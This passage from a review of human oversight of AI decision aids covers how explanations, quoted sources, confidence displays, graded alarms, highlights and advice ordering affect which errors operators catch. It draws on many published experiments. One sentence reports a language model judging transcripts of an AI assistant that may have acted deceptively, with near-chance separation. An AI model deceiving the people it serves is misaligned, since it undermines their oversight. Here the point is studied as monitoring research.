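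Of the 29 tasks in Fok and Weld's table, 18 used feature weights or highlighted words, and none gave clear evidence that the explanations produced complementary performance. One of the 18 comes from *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), which tested highlighted words on reviews and written reasons on logic problems. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the aid were about equally accurate. This matters because an explanation that merely persuades people will improve results whenever the aid is much more accurate than they are. On these tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept the aid's advice whether it was right or wrong, and teams did no better than when people saw only the advice and a confidence score.

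Feature weights did help in one experiment, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). They led people to accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice. That might be worthwhile for an organisation whose operators reject too much correct advice, but it wouldn't help them catch more errors.

### Visible model internals

Some aids are simple enough to show in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether seeing how a model works helps people correct it. Participants estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with help from a formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some participants saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added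 for each bathroom.

The formula worked fairly well on ordinary apartments but overpriced unusual ones. The hardest test was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, where the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price. Participants who saw the formula could see the cause of the error, yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who saw only the result. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same outcome. People who saw a version of the formula with only two features were the best at predicting its prices, but that didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

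Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra figures drew attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the message gave estimates further from the inflated price, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. The message took a few seconds to read and gave people a fact about the apartment that they could judge for themselves, without any information about the model.

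(In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they met the model, and seeing the formula did no harm there either. Several other things differed in that experiment, so the order of the work may not be the whole reason.)

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their odd apartments by reading the model's formula, noticing how much value it gave to bathrooms and working out where it would fail. Seeing the internals therefore helped with a general search for the model's weak points, although it hindered people who were pricing a particular apartment. The experiments used members of the public and a single type of model, so a property valuer might do better. Still, it seems wise to give the internals to whoever lists the possible errors and to keep them off the operator's main screen unless the operator asks for them.

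### Highlighted image regions

Aids that read images often colour the areas that most influenced the result. This can reveal that the aid responded to the wrong part of the picture. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, which should worry any radiologist. But an aid can highlight the right place and still misread what is there. Highlighting also doesn't help with a tumour that the aid overlooked, since nothing draws attention to it.

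Operators may miss an error even when a highlight could reveal it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without an aid, their diagnoses were correct 73 per cent of the time. Advice from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When highlighted X-rays accompanied the biased advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Advice from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without highlights and by 4.4 points with them.

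The highlights for the biased models marked areas with little bearing on the diagnosis. To use this clue, the clinicians would have had to know that a highlight in an odd place is a reason to distrust the advice, and then make the diagnosis from the beginning, which the highlights made no easier.

### Written reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal contradictions, as well as false statements about subjects the reader already knows. It mostly hides missing steps, as the experiment by Park and colleagues showed, and false statements about unfamiliar subjects, which may be the ones the reader needed help with.

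Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of written explanations and links to sources. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. For Theta's explanations, the researchers had ChatGPT write one paragraph explaining why the right answer to each question was right and another explaining why the wrong answer was right. Participants saw an answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta, with d′ calculated from the percentages.

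| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people challenged right answers more often than wrong ones. They did so because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. The explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65 per cent of the time, and adding an explanation reduced that to 28 per cent.

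A few of the explanations did help people catch errors, by accident. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. The comparison rests on three particular questions, which may have been easier in other ways. It does fit the general argument, because readers could check the answer by dividing one population figure by the other, although most evidently did not.

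Mishra and colleagues obtained a similar result for explanations with a newer model, GPT-5.1. Participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, and an explanation raised their acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved overall accuracy by about 3 points, but nothing suggests that they did so by exposing errors.

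### Quoted sources

In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, sources were the only addition that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Sources raised d′ by almost half a unit. That isn't a large gain, but the readers were not experts and the questions were hard.

The gain might have been larger if more people had opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never did, and only 45 opened at least one link every time they had the chance. Those who clicked spent longer on the question, 2.1 minutes against 1.1. When Theta was wrong, they got the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when people had links and ignored them. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Even 37 per cent is low, given that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some people must have opened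 a page that contradicted Theta and either missed the passage or disbelieved it.

An obvious improvement, then, is to put the relevant passage next to the advice. Fok and Weld use the question of where Albert Einstein was born. If the aid answers "Ulm" and shows a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born there, the reader can verify the answer in a few seconds. Highlighted text did not work for the film review, but it works here because one sentence is enough to settle the question. Two of the five tasks with verifiable explanations in their table are quiz tasks of roughly this kind.

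A quotation can reveal that the source does not support the advice. It doesn't reveal errors in the source itself or information the aid left out, such as a later judgment that overruled the case or a second study with the opposite result. The quotation may also be invented, as some were in the *Al-Haroun* filings. Ordinary software can guard against that by searching the source for the exact words and withholding any quotation it can't find. That leaves the operator to judge whether the passage supports the advice, which still requires a person.

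Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, also found signs that evidence helps, this time with experts. In their quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI systems built on somewhat older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For one type of question, each team agreed on its own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then made a final decision. The teams were right 42.8 per cent of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7 per cent afterwards. Their final score was also higher than the 77.6 per cent they would have got by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

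The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI answer was correct and whether the team would choose it. The best predictors of a correct answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76 per cent accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72 per cent). The teams' choices followed more superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70 per cent) and how closely its wording resembled the question (66 per cent). Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on specific evidence from the question, was among the top six predictors of both correctness and the teams' choices.

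In one round, an AI system agreed with the team's answer with 95 per cent confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80 per cent confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited the text of the question, and switched to its answer, which was correct. In general, explanations that cited specific clues were associated with a 12 per cent increase in teams abandoning wrong answers. But explanations were not randomly assigned, and systems that cite evidence may simply be better systems. Another language model scored some of the features, including understanding and coherence, and its scores may partly reflect whether the answer appeared correct. Because the teams liked quotations as such, a developer who rewards explanations that people accept could get more quotations without more evidence.

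### Advice split into its parts

An aid can also show intermediate results. Many current systems combine photographs, text and figures into one recommendation, and Mishra and colleagues tested whether people do better when they also see a separate result for each kind of input. In their study, 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged 16 real used-car listings with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Everyone saw an overall verdict of "reasonable" or "overpriced". Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw written explanations.

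Across the experiment, participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so only about a third of their overrides were right. The table compares the plainest display with the richest.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
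| Right advice overridden | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the richer display, the share of correct decisions rose by 5 points, but the catch rate fell by 8. Discrimination, calculated as d′, was about 0.31 with the plain display and 0.38 with the rich one, which is practically no change. People had mostly become more willing to agree with the advice. Because the advice was right three times out of four, agreeing more often raised their scores, but accepting every verdict would have scored 75 per cent, higher than any group's average.

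When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, much as the two positions that the Royal Majesty's autopilot compared came from the same instruments.

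In other systems, disagreement between the parts may well predict errors, which could make it a useful warning. The participants could not learn whether it did in the system they used, because nobody told them which of their decisions were right. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict implies about reliability. Agreement would then no longer falsely reassure operators, but nobody has yet shown that they would act on the warning.

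### Choosing by grade of error

The three grades of error need different explanations. If an error is visible in the output, such as a dose ten times too high, the operator doesn't need to know how the aid arrived at it, and extra figures may distract them. At most, it is probably worth adding a short warning about what is unusual in the case.

If an operator could spot an error by comparing the advice with a source or record, the explanation should show the two together. For example, it could show the previous prescription beside the draft, or the quoted paragraph beside the legal claim. The passage or figure should come straight from the source, because an aid that has misread a record may repeat the mistake in its explanation. Explanations can help most in these cases, because the operator already knows enough to recognise the error and lacks only the time to look things up.

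When an error would otherwise show only if somebody redid the work, an explanation helps the operator find it only if it makes the answer quicker to check than to redo. A proposed route or pair of factors can be checked this way, as can a calculation set out in steps that the operator can follow. There is no such check for a forecast of whether a borrower will repay, or for a recommendation of the usual drug when the diagnosis is mistaken. In those cases, a fluent paragraph of reasons will mainly make the operator more likely to agree, so it is better to leave it out and instead get an independent second opinion or find out later how the cases ended.

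The best type of explanation also depends on which mistake does more harm. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people caught the most errors with sources alone, but they accepted more right answers when they also had an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, sources plus an explanation would give more correct answers overall once the assistant was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Most aids worth buying are more accurate than that. Sources alone would then make sense only where a missed error does much more harm than a needless challenge.

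A team can test an explanation on paper before building anything. For each wrong output on its list, the team writes down what the aid would display, including the explanation, and compares this with the display for a correct output. Suppose a child who weighs 20 kg is recorded as weighing 24 kg, and the aid calculates the dose correctly from the recorded weight. The screen would show "360 mg (15 mg/kg, 24 kg)", exactly as it would for a child who does weigh 24 kg. Displaying the weight doesn't expose this error unless the pharmacist can see the child or the screen also shows last month's weight.

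## Showing the operator how uncertain the advice is

An uncertainty signal shows the operator which advice is most likely to be wrong. It can be a percentage beside a diagnosis, a highlighted word in a draft or a blank where the advice would normally be. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver displayed the letters DR for as long as the positions were estimates. That signal was accurate, but it was small and behind the officers' console. The signals in many current aids are easy to see but are a poor guide to which outputs are wrong.

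### Calibration and separation

An aid is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs labelled "90 per cent" are correct. Separation is the extent to which wrong outputs get lower confidence than right ones. An operator looking for errors needs separation most, and an aid can be well calibrated without it. Both aids in this invented example are right 900 times in 1,000.

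| | Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 91% | 500 | 455 | 45 |
| Aid A | 89% | 500 | 445 | 55 |
| Aid B | 99% | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| Aid B | 54% | 200 | 108 | 92 |

Each stated percentage matches the share of right outputs in its row, so both aids are perfectly calibrated. But aid A's right outputs have an average confidence of 90.0 per cent, and its wrong outputs average 89.9 per cent. An operator who checked the half with lower confidence would reach only 55 of the 100 errors. For aid B, the averages are 93.6 and 57.6 per cent, and an operator who checked the 200 outputs with lower confidence would reach 92 errors.

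A common measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Aid A scores 0.53 and aid B scores 0.90.

Real models can behave like aid A. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a language model from 2025, judged 306 transcripts in which an AI assistant might have been acting deceptively. It was right 76.8 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence was too high. Standard statistical corrections reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 5 percentage points, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.5. On a broader set of questions, the same model's AUROC was about 0.8.

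Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor separation between right and wrong outputs. If outputs labelled 95 per cent are right only 80 per cent of the time, the developer can change the label to 80. Relabelling keeps the outputs in the same order, so it can't improve separation. Operators can still use a badly calibrated signal to decide what to check first, provided it tends to rank wrong outputs below right ones.

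### Confident errors

An uncertainty signal does not warn operators about errors made with high confidence. A model's confidence mostly reflects how well an input matches patterns in its training data, and an unfamiliar input can closely match one of those patterns by chance. If an X-ray aid was trained on thousands of fractures but never on a new implant whose edge looks like a fracture line, it may report a fracture with 98 per cent confidence. Wrong input data can also lead to confident errors. If an aid calculates a dose correctly from a wrong weight, nothing in the calculation will lower its confidence.

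Some methods estimate uncertainty by running a model several times on the same question and comparing the answers. If the answers conflict, at least some must be wrong, but if the model repeats the same false claim every time, the measured uncertainty is at its lowest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way of estimating uncertainty phrase by phrase, describes this as a blind spot.

Xu and colleagues measured how many errors can be missed when people review only the answers a model is unsure of. Of 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini got 85 wrong that most of the people who tried them got right. A rule that sent low-confidence questions to people caught only 9 of those 85. The model's average confidence on the other 76 was 70 per cent, close to its 77 per cent average on questions that it got right and people got wrong.

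### A number or band for each recommendation

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

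The updated display could show pilots when to doubt the aid, which an overall reliability figure can't do because it is the same on every approach. The pilots were also experts who could tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether their response had worked, so they had a second source of evidence when confidence was low.

An experiment with a language model lacked those advantages. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US adults without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions each, with answers from GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw words shaded red if the model had given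 them a low probability. The table shows the estimated share of answers that participants accepted and the d′ calculated from it.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

The differences in d′ are small enough to be chance, and so are those in overall accuracy, which ranged from 61.7 to 65.7 per cent. The single score made participants less confident in their own answers without making those answers better. The scores themselves may partly explain these results. The researchers simply asked the model for them and did not select answers with good scores, because they wanted to test what current systems would show. Some participants noticed that the model's certainty did not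 always match the quality of its answers.

Designers can group percentages into bands such as "high", "medium" and "low". Bands are quicker to read, but "high" may mean 80 per cent to one operator and 99 to another. Printing the observed error rate beside each band probably helps, for example "low: 1 in 3 of these was wrong last month".

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm has one threshold, and a graded alarm has two or more. Suppose an aid raises 100 alarms and 20 of them are true. An operator who finds that four in five are false may start to ignore them all. If the aid shows its 20 strongest alarms in red and the rest in amber, perhaps 14 of the red alarms and 6 of the amber are true. The red alarms are then right 70 per cent of the time and worth a quick response. The amber alarms are right less than 8 per cent of the time, and operators may well dismiss them all, including the 6 that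 are true.

The grades therefore need labels that state their measured reliability. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that people may keep depending on diagnostic automation that is right less than about 75 per cent of the time (a d′ of 1.35), even if they would do better by ignoring it. An operator who treats red alarms as near-certain when they are right 70 per cent of the time could make the same mistake.

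Grading alarms also doesn't help with cases below the lowest threshold, which trigger no alarm. The drone-monitoring experiment by Jackson and colleagues suggested that people can come to doubt an aid's alarms and still trust it when it gives none. An amber grade with many false alarms therefore won't necessarily make operators check more carefully when there is no alarm.

### Highlighted words and code

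A drafted letter or program contains many claims or instructions, and usually only a few are wrong. Highlighting the doubtful parts could save the operator a lot of checking, if the highlights match the errors. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for each one. These probabilities are easy to obtain, so early designs highlighted the least probable tokens. But a token can have a low probability just because many others would have worked as well. A new variable in a program could be called "total", "sum" or "result", and the model might give each name a low probability even though all three work.

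Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared such highlights with highlights on code that programmers were predicted to change. Thirty programmers at a technology company each had up to ten minutes to correct each of three faulty Python programs, generated in 2022 by Codex, an OpenAI model. Each programmer had one program without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens and one with highlights on predicted edits. To predict the edits, the researchers had asked six other programmers to correct each program, then highlighted every token that at least four of them had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

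| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per program | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged when not highlighted | – | 77% | 54% |

Programmers worked significantly faster with predicted-edit highlights than with low-probability highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Low-probability highlights barely affected which tokens programmers changed, but programmers changed predicted-edit tokens more often when those tokens were highlighted (last two rows).

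One of the programs was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted 0 to every result. The low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return", while the only predicted edit was the 0. Deleting the 0 made the program pass every test provided, but the program still failed in one special case. Three of the nine programmers with the predicted edit missed that case, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights. The three with the predicted edit submitted their code sooner on average than the others who missed the case. This proves little with so few people, but it would fit with some of them fixing the highlighted error and not checking for others.

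The comparison favors predicted edits, because the predictions came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code from records of past edits. Codex is also several generations old, but token probabilities still seem to have the same weakness. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that uncertainty about individual tokens does not always match correctness, particularly when a model works from material in its prompt.

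In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading the low-probability words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent. This may be because most words in a wrong answer are ordinary, so most of the text stays unshaded and looks sound. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The diagram with a score for each step had a different side effect. Participants who saw it opened links on 31.8 per cent of questions, compared with 55.7 per cent for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web on 24.7 per cent instead of 34.2. They seem to have used the scores as a substitute for outside evidence. (Each display came with its own method of estimating uncertainty as well as its own layout, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.)

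Operators also need to know what to do about a highlight. Some programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues complained that they couldn't tell whether to delete the highlighted code or add to it. Showing the underlying data may help. *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments in which 371 people in total used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. Raw data beside the forecast helped more when the forecast was 70 per cent reliable than when it was 90 per cent reliable, though this was only a trend. If it holds, designers with limited screen space should give priority to showing sources for doubtful outputs.

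### Hedged wording

An aid can also express uncertainty in its wording. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers flagged more errors in hedged reasoning than in confident reasoning. The exact words seem to matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

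Hedges, like percentages, need to distinguish likely errors from sound advice. If "may" appears in every sentence, readers can't use it to find the wrong ones. It is better to tie the wording to the model's own confidence. Doing this with explanations produced one of the more promising results in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people use AI advice that may contain invented information. It narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how accurate the model was. Errors made with high confidence would still be worded confidently.

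### Sets of candidate answers

An aid can show every answer it can't rule out, instead of one answer with a percentage. A statistical method called conformal prediction builds these sets of answers with a guarantee about how often they contain the right one. Suppose the developer wants a guarantee of 90 per cent and has 99 past cases with known answers that weren't used to train the model.

For each past case, the developer calculates how badly the right answer fitted the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer. The developer sorts these 99 scores from low to high and takes the 90th as the cut-off. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined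 ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right answer in the set. In general, with n past cases and an allowed failure rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model needs large sets to meet it. But it applies to the average over all cases, not to each kind of case. Suppose half of the sets contain three answers and always include the right one. The other half contain a single answer, which can then be wrong 20 per cent of the time without breaking the guarantee. An operator may read a single answer as near-certain, so these are confident errors again. The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases differ from the old ones, for example after a hospital buys a different scanner. Nor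 does it cover whether the operator picks the right answer from the set.

Zhang, Hullman and colleagues tested conformal sets on people labelling images, in a 2024 experiment that Xu and colleagues cite. The sets gave some advantage on images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were small. On easy images, people did no better with the sets than with a single suggestion or a list of fixed length.

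Xu and colleagues themselves tested a list of two answers, which carries no guarantee. They chose questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and gave 46 people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Other people answered the same questions without these suggestions. The table shows how often people were right on the 122 questions in the final test.

| | Without suggestions | With two candidates | Gain |
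|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |

The gain of 17.4 points was statistically significant, but the gain of 5.3 points was not. The researchers counted the AI as right or wrong by its main answer, the most common of 20 attempts, so a candidate could be correct even when the AI was counted as wrong. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61.0 per cent of the time. They also tended to settle on the first candidate and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

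A second candidate may still help when the AI is wrong. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13, while the interval for the larger gain runs from 6 to 29, so the true gains could be similar. The questions that the AI got wrong were also much harder for people without suggestions. Still, the participants caught few of the AI's errors, and their overall accuracy with two candidates was 38.3 per cent, almost the same as the AI's 37.7.

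### Abstention

An aid can withhold its advice when its confidence is low. In the process control simulation by Wickens and colleagues, missing advice reduced accuracy less than wrong advice did, so withholding doubtful advice is often safer than showing it. If aid B in the first table withheld its 200 less confident outputs, only 8 (1 per cent) of the other 800 would be wrong. If aid A withheld half of its outputs, 9 per cent of the rest would still be wrong.

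When an aid withholds advice, the operator has to handle the case alone, so abstention improves accuracy only if the operator does better on those cases than the aid would have. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 per cent of the 952 test questions and people, by majority vote, on 49.9 per cent. The best rule for choosing between them by confidence reached 69.3 per cent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached 77.8 per cent, so people were right on some questions the model got wrong, but the model's confidence rarely identified those questions. The participants were not specialists, and a hospital or law firm might gain more.

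### Descriptions of where the aid fails

The review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that an aid can be wrong have had weak and mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

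Descriptions of where an aid tends to fail look more promising. The review cites experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on three kinds of task, in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the aid more appropriately. A prescriber who knows that an alert system often misses medicines that are dangerous for patients with kidney disease can check the drug reference for those patients and save time on the others. A description such as "less accurate on complex cases" would be much less useful, because the prescriber would have to decide which cases were complex.

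A list of the aid's weak spots can also warn operators about errors the aid makes with high confidence, because the list is based on the aid's past record instead of its current confidence. But it covers only the failures that somebody has already found, and operators may take it to mean that the aid is safe everywhere else.

### What happens to unflagged outputs

*SpanUQ* warns that readers who see highlights on part of a text may reasonably assume that a person or software has checked the rest. The film readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues seem to have made a similar assumption about films without marks. Flagging some outputs can therefore lead operators to catch more of the errors in those outputs and fewer of the errors in all the others.

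The illustration with 10,000 recommendations shows how large this effect can be. Without flags, the operators caught 78 of the 200 errors, or 39 per cent. Suppose the aid flags a tenth of its outputs, including 120 of the errors, and operators check the flagged outputs closely but the rest less carefully than before. The new catch rates are invented too.

| | Errors | Share caught | Errors caught |
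|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 200 | 39% | 78 |
| With flags: flagged outputs | 120 | 60% | 72 |
| With flags: unflagged outputs | 80 | 15% | 12 |
| With flags: total | 200 | 42% | 84 |

Operators catch only 6 more errors with the flags than without them. If they had kept catching 39 per cent of the 80 errors in unflagged outputs, they would have caught 31 of those and 103 errors in total. If they had stopped checking unflagged outputs altogether, they would have caught 72 in total, fewer than with no flags.

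Operators have some reason to relax when an output is unflagged. Fewer than 1 in 100 unflagged outputs is wrong, compared with 2 in 100 overall, and skimming 9,000 of them saves a lot of time. An organisation might be content with 84 catches for much less work. But a manager who looked only at the flagged outputs would see a catch rate of 60 per cent and probably greatly overestimate how much the flags had helped. The display can at least avoid encouraging operators to relax further, for instance by not putting a green tick on unflagged outputs.

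### Setting the threshold and measuring the rest

A flag is worth showing when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the extra checking. That gives a rough threshold:

chance that the output is wrong > cost of the extra check ÷ (rise in catch rate × cost of a missed error)

Suppose a flag makes the operator spend 2 more minutes on an output and raises the chance of catching an error from 15 to 60 per cent, and a missed error takes 120 minutes to repair. The flag then saves time on average if the output's chance of error is above 2 ÷ (0.45 × 120), or about 4 per cent. That chance should be estimated from past outputs with known answers, grouped by the aid's stated confidence, because the stated percentages may be badly calibrated.

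The operators' time also limits how many flags they can deal with. In the illustration, the flags cover 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and 9 per cent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. The signal detection formula then gives the approximate effect of moving the threshold:

| Outputs flagged | Errors covered, out of 200 | Errors per 100 flags | Errors left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
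| 5% | 89 | 18 | 111 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 | 80 |
| 20% | 152 | 8 | 48 |

If operators kept catching 60 per cent of the errors in flagged outputs and 15 per cent of those in unflagged outputs, they would catch 70 errors with 5 per cent of outputs flagged and 98 with 20 per cent flagged. Flagging only 5 per cent would be worse than using no flags, because more than half of the errors would be in unflagged outputs, which operators would check less carefully. But the catch rates probably won't stay the same. With 20 per cent flagged, 12 flags in 13 are false, and operators may tire of them. If their catch rate on flagged outputs fell to 45 per cent, they would catch only 76 errors, again fewer than with no flags. A team therefore has to try more than one threshold with real operators and count the total errors caught at each.

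It should also count subtle errors separately. Of the 200 errors in the illustration, 40 are coarse, and the operators caught 36 of those without any flags. Flags that cover 120 errors could cover all 40 coarse ones but only half of the 160 subtle ones.

To find the errors that the flags miss, someone needs to check a random sample of unflagged outputs thoroughly, without knowing what the operator decided. The sample gives the error rate among unflagged outputs and the share of those errors that the operator caught. Turning the flags off for a random share of the work provides a comparison. If operators catch fewer of the same kinds of unflagged error when the flags are on, they are probably checking unflagged outputs less carefully. The time they spend on each unflagged output may show this sooner, since measuring it doesn't require waiting for errors.

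The sample has to be large. If 1 per cent of unflagged outputs are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain no errors about one time in 20. Any errors in the sample are worth examining as well as counting. If most of them involve one kind of case, such as scans from a new machine, the aid's confidence is probably too high on all such cases. It is then better to flag every scan from that machine than to lower the threshold for everything.

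## Arranging the order of work and second checks

An aid's advice can appear before the operator has judged the case, after the operator has recorded a judgement, or only when the operator asks for it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes two of these arrangements from radiology. In the second-reader approach, the radiologist reads the images first without the AI results and then with them. In the concurrent-reader approach, the results are on the screen throughout. Changing the order doesn't require changing the aid, but it affects which errors get through and how much correct advice the operator uses.

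### Advice before or after the operator's judgement

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording a diagnosis, which they could then change. The table covers the findings on which radiologists usually agree, and d′ is calculated from the percentages.

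| | AI results from the start | AI results after a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI results rejected | 62% | 66% |
| Right AI results rejected | 4% | 6% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The differences and the groups were both small, so chance could explain the results. But the pattern looks like a change of criterion. Radiologists who had committed themselves rejected slightly more of the AI's results, whether right or wrong, and were no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Over all findings, they were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the other group and 94 per cent for the AI alone.

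They also hardly used the advice, changing only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's results, or about 5 per cent of those where they and the AI disagreed. Radiologists have little wish to reopen a case they have finished, and the aid had almost no effect in this group.

Seeing the AI's results from the start influenced the radiologists more, mostly on non-urgent findings. When the AI flagged a non-urgent finding, 76 per cent of the radiologists' diagnoses agreed with it if they had seen the flag from the start, compared with 65 per cent if they had not. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have checked critical findings more carefully because a mistake could kill the dog.

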